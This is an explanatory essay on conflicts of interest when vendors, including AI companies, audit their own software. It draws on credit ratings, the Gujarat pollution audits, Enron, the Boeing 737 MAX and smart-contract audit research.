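Credit rating agencies face this kind of choice. They judge how likely a borrower, called the issuer, is to repay investors, and the issuer usually pays for the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this arrangement. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency gets private but imperfect information about which it is. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy it, and pays only if the agency publishes it. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one.

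Some investors in the model understand this conflict, while others take ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment fails, investors discover whether the agency lied, and a lying agency loses its future profits. The agency therefore inflates ratings whenever the fee exceeds those profits multiplied by the chance of being caught. For example, if 90% of the investments an agency judges to be bad are bad, and 20% of bad investments fail, a lie has an 18% chance of being discovered. An agency with $10 million of future profits would lie for any fee above $1.8 million.

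Issuers will pay more for a good rating when more investors trust it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in boom times, when fewer investments fail and investors check less. They also find that two competing agencies often serve investors worse than one, because the issuer can show whichever rating it prefers. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Adding more auditors may therefore not make audits more honest if the auditee still pays for them and chooses what to publish.

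Even a long record of honest self-audits may not mean that a vendor's future audits will be honest. In a model of credit rating agencies, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2008) found that an agency may report accurately until investors trust it and then use that trust to sell inflated ratings.

### Disclose or conceal

A vendor that audits itself earns no fee for a good rating, but it can lose sales by disclosing a fault. Let D be the cost of disclosure, including lost sales and the expense of getting customers to update. If the vendor conceals the fault, it loses an amount C only if outsiders find the fault, which happens with probability q. The expected cost of concealment is then qC, and a vendor that cares only about money discloses when D < qC.

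Suppose disclosing a fault costs a vendor $2 million and being caught concealing it costs $20 million. The vendor gains by disclosing if outsiders have more than a 10% chance of finding the fault. If only a few experts can search for it, that chance might be 5%, and concealment would cost $1 million on average, half as much as disclosure. If cheap AI lets thousands of people search and the chance rises to 40%, concealment would cost $8 million on average, so the vendor would save money by disclosing.

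This is a good reason to expect AI to make vendors more candid, but q will not rise equally for every product. Anyone can search open-source code, and a determined outsider can take apart a program installed on a customer's computer. Outsiders have much less to examine when the product runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor can also repair such a product without telling anyone. The repair makes customers safer, but a buyer who studies the vendor's public record will think its engineering is better than it is.

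If the vendor used a publicly available model to find a fault, somebody else will probably find it soon, but if it used a stronger, unreleased model, outsiders may not find the fault for a long time. Vendors have a good reason to restrict their best security models, since attackers would use them too, but these restrictions also keep q low for faults in the vendors' own products.

What a vendor loses by being caught also depends on whether anyone can prove that it knew about the fault. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake after a failure, an assumption they call somewhat extreme. A software vendor can say that its scan missed the fault, and outsiders may have no way to check.

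In the example, suppose that $3 million of the $20 million is the cost of having the fault and $17 million is the penalty for hiding it. If outsiders can prove concealment only one time in ten, the vendor's expected cost once they find the fault is $4.7 million. Even with q at 40%, concealment then costs $1.88 million on average, slightly less than the $2 million cost of disclosure. Cheap searching by outsiders is therefore not enough to deter concealment unless someone can also prove what the vendor knew, for instance from a log of every run.

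A vendor that fears such a log could avoid finding faults by leaving an old component out of the scan, or by using a weaker model on the parts it worries about. It would then have no known fault to conceal. In DeAngelo's terms, this would lower the chance of discovering a fault rather than the chance of reporting it. Companies could once argue that a thorough search was too expensive. That excuse is much weaker when a scan costs a few dollars, particularly if Urbelis is right that courts will ask why a company did not run one.

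### Twenty runs and one clean report

Audit shopping lets a seller mislead buyers without making a false statement. The seller obtains several honest audits and shows only the favourable one. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) studied this in credit ratings. In their model, as Bolton and colleagues summarise it, agencies report their information truthfully, but some investors are naive about how issuers select ratings. An issuer gains more by shopping when the information is noisier, because the ratings are then more likely to differ.

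AI audits are noisy in this sense, because two scans of the same code can give different results. Suppose a product has one serious fault, each scan has a 10% chance of missing it, and the seller runs twenty scans. If the scans are independent, the chance that all twenty find the fault is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the seller has an 88% chance of getting at least one clean report. Twenty scans of a small smart contract would cost $24.40 at the $1.22 per scan that Xiao and colleagues paid, compared with $1.2 million for twenty human audits at $60,000 each.

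A clean report is weak evidence that a product is sound once sellers run many scans and show only the best result. Suppose half the products on the market have a fault that a single scan misses about 10% of the time, and the AI never flags a sound product by mistake. If each seller runs one scan, a buyer who sees a clean report can be 91% confident that the product is sound. If every seller runs up to twenty scans and shows the best, that confidence falls to 53%, barely above the 50% the buyer would have without a report.

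Repeated runs are very useful, however, to an auditor who wants to find the fault. An auditor who pools the findings of all twenty runs will miss it only if every run misses it. With independent runs, the chance of that is 1 in 10²⁰.

Real runs are not independent, because the same model reads the same code each time and may well overlook a fault it has overlooked before. The table compares three cases, all with an average miss rate of 10%. In the middle case, the model never finds 5% of faults and misses each of the others in about 5.3% of runs.

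| How the runs miss faults | Chance that at least one of 20 runs is clean | Chance that all 20 runs together miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 88% | Almost zero |
| Partly for a shared reason | 68% | 5% |
| Always the same faults | 10% | 10% |

When AI audits tend to miss the same faults, a vendor has more trouble shopping for a lenient result, but combining the audits is also less useful. A vendor can get around this by switching models or changing the instructions, and an honest auditor would try the same changes to catch more faults. The extent to which related models share blind spots therefore matters to both.

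A product with several faults is harder to pass off as clean. If it has five independent faults, there is only about a 1 in 5,000 chance that any of twenty runs misses them all. But the seller may not need a perfect report. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the twenty reports omits two or more of the faults, and the seller can choose to show that report.

Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay for a rating before they see it, and that every rating an issuer requests be made public. Payment in advance stops agencies from inflating ratings to earn a fee, and publication stops issuers from hiding bad ones. But an agency that gets paid regardless has less reason to invest in accuracy, so Bolton and colleagues suggest that regulators also oversee its methods. They concede that issuers could still shop informally for ratings despite the publication rule. In an AI audit, a seller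 could run the same model privately, adjust the scope until the result came out clean, and then safely publish the single official run.

### The motive to find too much

A company that charges for scans and repairs may also gain by reporting faults that do not matter. Economists call such services credence goods because the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the category, with repairs as a typical example. A car owner whose engine works again cannot tell whether the repair required the expensive part.

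Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways to cheat such a buyer. A seller can provide too little (undertreatment), provide more than the buyer needs (overtreatment), or bill for more than it provides (overcharging). In security, undertreatment could mean a quick scan of code that needed a thorough one, overtreatment could mean an elaborate repair of a harmless flaw, and overcharging could mean billing for a thorough scan that the vendor never ran.

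Their main result is that ordinary competition can prevent all three if customers are alike and each is in effect committed to the seller who made the diagnosis. This also requires that either the customer can verify which treatment he received or the seller is liable for providing too little. If customers can verify the treatment but the seller is not liable, the seller does best by setting prices that earn the same profit on each treatment. It then has no reason to recommend the wrong one, and customers can see this from the prices.

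Suppose a quick check costs a vendor $10 to run and a long repair session costs $100. If the vendor adds 50% to its costs, it earns $5 on the check and $50 on the repair, so it gains by recommending repairs. If it charges a flat $120 for whatever the code needs, it earns $110 on the check and only $20 on the repair, so it gains by doing too little. If it charges its cost plus $30, it earns the same amount on either service and has no financial reason to favor one.

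Anthropic charges Claude Security customers for the computing they use, so its pricing resembles the first case if its profit rises with usage. Xint charges a fixed price per test, which is closer to the second.

Another remedy is to separate finding flaws from fixing them, as many countries do in medicine by barring doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. A customer could have one vendor's AI find the flaws and another's repair them. However, the second AI would have to repeat some of the first's analysis of the code around each flaw, so the customer would pay for that work twice.

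The theory fits security imperfectly, because what customers can detect is almost reversed. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, customers notice when they get too little treatment, because the car still does not start, but never find out when they get too much. Software with an overlooked flaw works normally until someone attacks it, while an engineer can often test whether a reported flaw is real. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* recommends accepting a finding only with evidence such as a small program that reproduces the problem, a failing test, or an argument showing how an attacker could reach it. This guards well against over-reporting, but it cannot reveal flaws the vendor left out.

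The recipient also has to spend time checking the findings. SRLabs, which sells security audits, notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 to reduce low-quality reports. It also describes a change to OpenSC, a library for smart cards, that one observer thought the developers had made partly to stop automated complaints about a harmless piece of code. Both cases show that findings produced with little effort can waste people's time, but neither involves an AI vendor inflating its results to sell repairs, and no such case has come to light.

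### Different arrangements, different motives

A vendor that audits itself wants its own engineers to see every fault but may want outsiders to see few of them. It can advertise the faults it has already fixed, since a large number makes its security tool look good. It has a motive to stay silent mainly about faults that are still open or that attackers may already have used, which are also the faults a hospital or an insurer most needs to know about.

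The vendor has less to hide in a same-vendor review because any flaws are in a customer's code, but its reputation is still at stake if its AI wrote that code. If Forrester is right that Anthropic's security checks help to sell Claude Code, Anthropic has a reason to find flaws before they embarrass it, but also a reason not to make Claude's code look bad.

The customer, though, runs the scan and sees the results directly, so the vendor would have to build any leniency into the product, for example by setting a high bar for what the scanner reports. Any customer could expose this by running a competitor's scanner on the same code, so q is high and deliberate leniency would not be worth the risk. The vendor is probably more tempted to over-report, since each repair session uses more of the computing it sells. A model's unintentional failure to catch the kinds of mistakes it makes itself may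 be a bigger problem than either bias.

When an outside firm audits the vendor with the vendor's AI, DeAngelo's argument applies directly. The firm wants to keep the vendor as a client, and its other clients give it a reason to be honest. But the firm also depends on the vendor for the AI, so a dispute over a finding could put its access to the AI at risk as well as its fee.

### What vendors do better

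One argument for letting vendors audit themselves is that they know more about their products than outsiders do. A vendor has the source code, the design documents, the history of past incidents and, in some cases, models that nobody else can use. An outside tester usually gets a few weeks and whatever access the contract allows. The vendor can also check each change before release, as Google does on its infrastructure, whereas an outside report describes the product as it was when tested.

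The vendor also has more to lose from a breach than most auditors do. Its customers may leave and sue, while an audit firm can limit its liability to little more than its fee. Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability too, which lowers C, but customers can still leave. A vendor with billions of dollars in sales has a much larger bond, in DeAngelo's sense, than a small audit firm.

These advantages can outweigh a good deal of leniency. In the example at the start of this section, the outside team told readers about 57% of the serious faults. A vendor whose AI finds 95% of them will tell readers about more if it reports over 60% of what the AI finds. If it reports 80%, readers learn of 76% of the faults. But a vendor following the disclosure condition would withhold the faults that are expensive to admit and hard for outsiders to find, and some of those could be the most serious.

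Many of those who argue that the author of code cannot audit it sell competing tools. *Why AI Can’t Verify Its Own Code*, which the security company Mend.io published in 2026, argues that an AI lab's incentive is to show that its model writes safe code, and presents Mend.io as the independent alternative. Checkmarx's *The Model That Wrote Your Code Can’t Secure It* compares a model that certifies its own code to a student grading their own exam, and promotes a test of Checkmarx's scanner against Claude Opus 4.7.

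Their interest does not make them wrong, and Mend.io's point about incentives follows from the same reasoning as the disclosure condition. But the exam comparison leaves out the customer, who can see the answers and pay someone else to mark them again. Buying from a rival does not remove every conflict either. A company that sells scanners benefits when its scanner finds a lot, and if the auditee chooses and pays it, it also has future fees to protect.

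## What happened in other industries when firms chose, paid or employed their own auditors?

An auditor whose client chooses and pays it has a motive to be lenient. To find out how often auditors act on that motive, someone has to repeat their checks and compare the results. Researchers did this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, and because they also changed the auditors' incentives at random, their experiment is stronger evidence than any scandal. The scandals involving credit ratings, Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX are still useful because they resemble the position of AI vendors in ways the Gujarat factories do not.

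### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories that were likely to pollute heavily to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant picked and paid an outside firm, as companies do for most penetration tests and SOC 2 reports. The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

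The safeguards did little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Visiting a textile plant, taking samples and having a laboratory analyse them would have cost around 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

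Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for 2009 and 2010. They chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges did back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

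Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the ordinary system. The table shows approximate results for all pollutants, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
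| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the ordinary system, 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors reported roughly two-thirds of those as within it. Under the reformed system, they did so for about one in seven. The false readings also tended to fall just below the limit. For airborne particles, ordinary auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. A plant that passes narrowly attracts less attention than one that passes easily, and making up a reading costs less than taking one.

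Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed rules, so the reform changed how firms reported, not just which firms did the audits.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, a drop that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. Part of this difference comes from extreme readings at a few of the other plants. Capping those readings cuts the estimate by between a third and a half, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

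Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This happened because honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator punished the violations they revealed, and it rarely punished small ones. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

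### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes, because every reformed plant got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would have worked alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no back-checks can keep the money and invent the readings as before. Back-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient still get more business. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements.

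Two comparisons offer weaker evidence. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after drifting down for a year. Auditors who had recently had a client back-checked also became more accurate at ordinary plants. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could have caused the changes.

Italy provides better evidence on the effect of appointment alone. Mayors there could choose the auditors of their own town's accounts until 2011, when a reform replaced their choice with a lottery. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the lottery was part of an austerity package, but each town switched only when its current auditor's term ended. Because of this staggered timing, researchers could separate the effect of the lottery from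 that of the austerity measures, which applied everywhere at once.

Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns with randomly assigned auditors had larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt. The gains were largest where the mayor had been most likely to have influence over the auditor. They were also larger when the auditor had more expertise, which suggests a drawback of random assignment, since it can select an auditor who is independent but knows too little. The study measures towns' finances, not the accuracy of their audits, so it supports the Gujarat result only indirectly.

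Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software that prevents officials and auditors from influencing the match. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Issuers paid Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate their investments, as in the model by Bolton and colleagues. Before the financial crisis, the two agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to thousands of investments built from American home loans. Historically, an AAA investment had less than a 1% chance of failing. In July 2007 the agencies downgraded the home-loan investments in bulk, and a Senate inquiry concluded that the downgrades were perhaps the "immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (Insurance Journal, 2011).

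The inquiry's documents show that pressure from customers reached individual analysts. The Center for Public Integrity's *Yielding to Wall Street, raters ‘drink the Kool-Aid’* reports that internal messages described the raters as "beholden" to the investment banks, which they called clients. Truthout reports that analysts were threatened with dismissal if they lost lucrative business.

Payment was only one cause, however. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* also lists inaccurate rating models and too few staff to rate new investments and monitor old ones. The law encouraged inflated ratings too, because many banks, insurers and pension funds could hold only highly rated assets and so wanted high ratings. A statute also barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, from examining the agencies' methods.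 Frank Raiter, who ran the mortgage ratings group at Standard & Poor's until 2005, put the SEC's lack of oversight first when he listed the reasons for the failure in his *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010).

A study by Strobl and Xia (2011), which Duflo and colleagues summarise, comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. It compares the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap was wider where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which is hard to explain by bad models alone.

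Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single rating agency. Its surveillance team, which worked separately from the business side, judged packages of debt more accurately than the team that produced the ratings, and the size of the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades. In DeAngelo's terms, the agency had discovered some of the faults but not reported them. The study is also evidence that in-house checkers can do good work when they do not have to win or keep customers.

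### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, such as tax work and consulting. Andersen had helped to design some of the transactions it audited. An investigation for Enron's board, led by William Powers, found that Andersen had also billed $5.7 million over several years for advice on partnerships that Enron used to make its accounts look better.

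The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. On DeAngelo's theory, Andersen should have been hard to influence because it had so much other business to lose. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, and the partner in charge there had much more to lose from its departure than the firm did. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting experts, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Andersen later lost all its other business too. A court convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and it had stopped auditing by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

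Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the act, public companies still pay for their own audits, but their auditors cannot sell them certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and internal auditing. The act also created a body to inspect and discipline audit firms. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen wanted to go further and make companies change auditors at fixed intervals, but Congress did not agree.

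This case resembles an audit of an AI vendor by a firm that also has other business with it, as Deloitte and PwC have with Anthropic. Such a firm could depend on the vendor for much more than the audit fee.

### Do other fees really corrupt audits?

Large-sample studies of whether consulting fees make auditors lenient have had mixed results. American companies began to disclose what they paid their auditors for other services in 2001. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, used these figures to test whether auditors who earned more from such services were less willing to warn that a financially distressed client might not survive. The study found no significant link, and none for audit fees either. It explains this by arguing that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs the extra income.

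In the same year, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson reported the opposite in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*. Companies that bought more non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, and they made larger accounting adjustments of the kind managers can use to move profit between years. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) then showed in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* that much of this result depended on how the adjustments were measured. The link between fees and adjustments disappeared after they allowed for each company's performance.

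Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) used a more direct sign of a bad audit, a later correction to the company's accounts. Their *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* found no consistent link between corrections and fees for designing information systems or for internal auditing, two services that Congress had just barred auditors from selling to their audit clients. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax work had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from it. Companies that paid them more for unspecified other services had more corrections.

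These results seriously challenge the view that any extra business ruins an audit, but they come from a market where investors can sue auditors for large sums. DeFond and colleagues also chose a test where leniency is easy to catch, since people notice when a company goes bankrupt without a warning from its auditor. The Gujarat auditors faced almost no such risk, and they misreported on a large scale. A software auditor whose contract excludes liability, and whose misses may never come to light, is in a position closer to theirs.

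### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Boeing is the closest parallel to a self-audit because its own employees did the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify every American aircraft design as safe, can delegate parts of that work to qualified people at the manufacturer. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives, who acted for the FAA even though Boeing appointed, paid and supervised them. Between 42 and 45 FAA employees oversaw them.

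The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democratic staff's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving it wrong data.

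Boeing's representatives knew of several problems that they did not pass on to the FAA:

- In 2013, one approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that a "new function" would bring more scrutiny and pilot training.
- In 2016, one asked whether MCAS could switch on repeatedly and what that would do to pilots. Boeing reviewed the question, decided that no requirement had been broken and made minor changes.
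- Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume four seconds.
- In 2017, one knew that a warning light for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet.

In most of these cases someone had found the fault, and the failure was in reporting it. No rule required the representatives to tell the FAA, and they dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing's managers under a system that the FAA had fully introduced by 2009. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not see undue pressure as a significant issue.

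The regulator's independence suffered as well. The committee describes cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including one about the 737 MAX's rudder cables. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general had found that the FAA's oversight of such programmes often found paperwork errors instead of safety problems, and checks of that kind would not have caught MCAS.

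### The good record of delegation

Yet delegation had worked for a long time. The FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. From 2010 to 2018 American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death. Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, rejected the idea that the system was broken, according to Good Morning America, but conceded that it could improve. The FAA also said its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

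The safety record reflects pilots, maintenance and air traffic control as well as certification, and it leaves out both 737 MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft. The committee looked only at Boeing's programme, so it cannot show that delegation usually fails. The most reasonable conclusion is that in-house checking can work well for designs that everyone understands. It was originally intended for such designs, and the FAA had meant to check new and safety-critical features itself. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later handed it to Boeing.

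### What carries over to software

An AI auditor has no career to protect and earns no fee. Nobody can threaten it with dismissal, as managers threatened the rating analysts, or take it off an account, as Andersen did with Bass. This removes one source of leniency, which is a real advantage over a human employee in the same position. But the vendor that owns the model has revenue at stake and still decides what to scan and what to disclose. At Boeing, the information didn't get from the people who had it to the regulator, and a machine that found more faults would not have changed that.

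The risk of losing a career can also make people more honest. Under the FAA's older system, engineers at Boeing reported directly to the agency, and a former engineer told the Seattle Times that they knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. A model has no licence to lose, and it is unlikely to go to the authorities. Much of what the House committee learned about Boeing, including the survey on undue pressure, came from whistleblowers. A self-audit that needs only a few people leaves fewer potential whistleblowers.

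Back-checks should suit software well because a second auditor can examine exactly the same version of a program. Pollution changes from day to day, so a Gujarat auditor could blame a mismatch on timing. AI also makes it affordable to repeat far more than 20% of audits, if the vendor gives the second auditor access. But no instrument can count a program's flaws the way one can measure a chimney's smoke, so two audits that find no flaws may both be wrong.

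In Gujarat, an audit priced below the cost of the laboratory work was almost certainly incomplete. An AI scan that costs a few dollars may be genuine, so people who rely on an audit can no longer spot a sham by its low price.

Aviation's record is also less reassuring for software because the causes of software failures are often harder to trace. When an aircraft crashes, investigators examine the design and publish their findings, so a manufacturer that certified its own mistake can expect them to find it. A company whose software leaks data may never learn which flaw the attackers used or whether its auditor had already seen it.

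## Have security audits chosen by the audited firm prevented breaches?

For most software, nobody knows how often attackers break into audited products, because many companies never report a breach. Smart contracts are an exception, because a theft leaves a public record on the blockchain and most audit reports are public, so researchers can compare the two. The projects also choose and pay their own auditors.

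For *Auditing Smart Contracts* (2023, last revised October 2025), Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 reports from more than 100 audit firms and bounty programmes. They linked the reports to protocols (online financial services, such as exchanges and lenders, that run on smart contracts) launched between January 2020 and January 2025. They also compiled a list of more than 300 hacks, with an average loss of over $20 million. Of the 4,108 protocols in their main sample, 46% had an audit before launch, and about 4% were hacked within six months of launch.

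### Why audited protocols suffered more hacks

In the study's basic comparison, audited protocols had about 36% higher odds of being hacked than unaudited ones, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

The likely reason is that riskier projects buy more audits. About 25% of audited protocols used oracles, compared with 12% of unaudited ones. Oracles feed outside data such as prices into a contract, which gives attackers another way in. Audited protocols were also about twice as likely to run across several blockchains, and they held more customer money. Landsman and colleagues compare this to police stations, which are more common in high-crime neighbourhoods but do not cause the crime.

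To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that an audit cuts any protocol's risk of a hack by a quarter, and that complex protocols are both riskier and more likely to buy an audit.

| | Audited | Hacks among them | Unaudited | Hacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex protocols | 700 | 42 (6%) | 300 | 24 (8%) |
| Simple protocols | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| All protocols | 900 | 45 (5%) | 1,100 | 40 (3.6%) |

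Audits help both kinds of protocol here, yet the audited group as a whole has the higher rate of hacks.

To compare like with like, the researchers paired 1,425 audited protocols with 1,425 unaudited ones that were similar in size, funding, use of oracles and other measurable features. The difference in hacks shrank by half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from about 18% lower odds of a hack with an audit to about 62% higher odds. If the pairs really were alike, a modest benefit from audits is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

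Matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as when a team orders an audit because it knows its code is shaky. Economists address these with an instrumental variable, something that changes how many protocols get audits but has no other effect on hacks. If audits prevent hacks, hacks should fall where the instrument increases audits.

In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a protocol had undergone an independent code audit. Landsman and colleagues expected this advice to matter most for protocols whose token holders vote on how to run them, since those investors could demand an audit. The share of these protocols with an audit rose by about 11 percentage points, but they found no effect on hacks. This is weaker evidence than the matched pairs, because the margin of error is about eight times the estimated effect on hacks.

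### Do the leading auditors do better?

The study also separates top-tier audit firms from the rest, counting a firm as top-tier if it ranked among the three that audited the most protocols in the previous six months. The label therefore measures popularity rather than skill. CertiK, PeckShield, Hacken, Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist dominate the group. Trail of Bits and OpenZeppelin, whose fees are among the highest known, are not among these six.

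In the basic comparison, clients of the leading firms had more hacks than unaudited protocols, presumably for the same reason as before. A standard statistical correction for audited protocols not being a random sample removed the difference but showed no benefit. The evidence that leading auditors prevent hacks comes from an instrumental variables analysis.

Landsman and colleagues used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as their main instrument. They reasoned that ChatGPT helped teams check their own code, and that teams with a public code repository were best placed to use it. After the release, those teams became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a leading auditor, a large drop given that only 23% of all protocols had one. The researchers then estimated that hiring a leading auditor lowers the chance of a hack. They also describe the losses as smaller, but that estimate is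 barely larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The instrument is valid only if ChatGPT affected hacks solely by changing who hired a leading auditor, which is hard to believe. If ChatGPT also reduced hacks by helping teams find their own bugs, the study would understate what leading auditors contribute. If it increased hacks by helping attackers read public code, the study would overstate their contribution. Results from another instrument, based on the blockchains where each protocol launched, also favour the leading firms. The benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on assumptions that nobody can test directly.

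### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a project invites outside researchers to look for flaws and pays for each one they report. Payments range from a few hundred dollars for a minor flaw to millions for a critical one. In the sample, audit firms did 91% of the audits before launch, while bounty hunters did 77% of those after launch, when the system was live and its code might have changed.

Landsman and colleagues found that protocols with a bounty programme were 0.4 percentage points less likely to be hacked than protocols without one. When they compared the same protocols with and without a bounty, the chance of a hack was 1.7 points lower with the bounty.

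Timing could explain some of this. Nearly 80% of hacks happened within six months of launch, so a protocol that opens a bounty later has already survived its most dangerous period. Many projects also start a bounty in response to a hack, which raised the likelihood of adopting one within six months by 15 to 20 percentage points, from about 10%. Bounties can then look effective even if the bounty hunters find nothing, because the hack is counted in the months before the bounty and the quiet period that follows is counted in the months with one.

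The researchers tried to rule out such explanations with the same ChatGPT instrument, and estimated a reduction of 28 percentage points in the chance of a hack within six months. That figure is too large to take literally, because only 4% of protocols are hacked in the six months after launch. The instrument also doesn't separate the effect of audits from that of bounties. After ChatGPT's release, teams with public code both hired fewer leading auditors and opened more bounties, so a change in hacks could come from either.

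There is good reason to think bounties work, because a hunter who finds nothing earns nothing. But no experiment like the one in Gujarat has randomly assigned audits or bounties to software projects, so nobody can be sure how much of the difference comes from the checking and how much from the kind of team that pays for it. The list of hacks also includes attacks on the infrastructure around a contract, which an audit of the code may not have covered.

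### How long a breach hurts the auditor

DeAngelo's theory relies on clients leaving an auditor that fails. Landsman and colleagues tested this on the six leading firms. Three months after a protocol was hacked, the market share of the firm that had audited it was about 4.2 percentage points lower, roughly a fifth of the average leading firm's share. The researchers could not detect a loss after six or twelve months.

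If a firm loses a fifth of its new business for three months, it loses about 5% of a year's new business. That is a far milder punishment than in the earlier illustration of DeAngelo's theory, where exposure drove away all of the auditor's other clients. A hack does not prove that the auditor was careless, so customers may have been right to forgive some of these firms. The estimates are also rough because the test included only six firms.

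The August 2021 hack of Poly Network, which cost more than $600 million, shows how an auditor can recover after a client is breached. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken had all audited the project before launch. CertiK published a detailed technical explanation within 48 hours, and its market share fell from about 35% to 25% before rebounding. PeckShield posted live updates on the stolen money and regained only part of its share. Hacken mostly reassured clients in private, and its share fell from between 15% and 20% to below 5%. One case cannot prove that publicity made the difference, but if it did, clients were rewarding the firms for explaining the theft rather than for doing a better audit.

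Customers responded to quality, or at least to reputation. Hacked protocols that had used a lesser-known auditor, or none, tended to move to a leading one. After six of the largest hacks, new protocols that used oracles became about 5 percentage points more likely to hire a leading firm. But hacked protocols that already had a leading auditor were not significantly more likely to change firms. Leading firms therefore lost few existing clients after their own failures and gained new ones after other firms' failures.

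### Seals for untrustworthy websites

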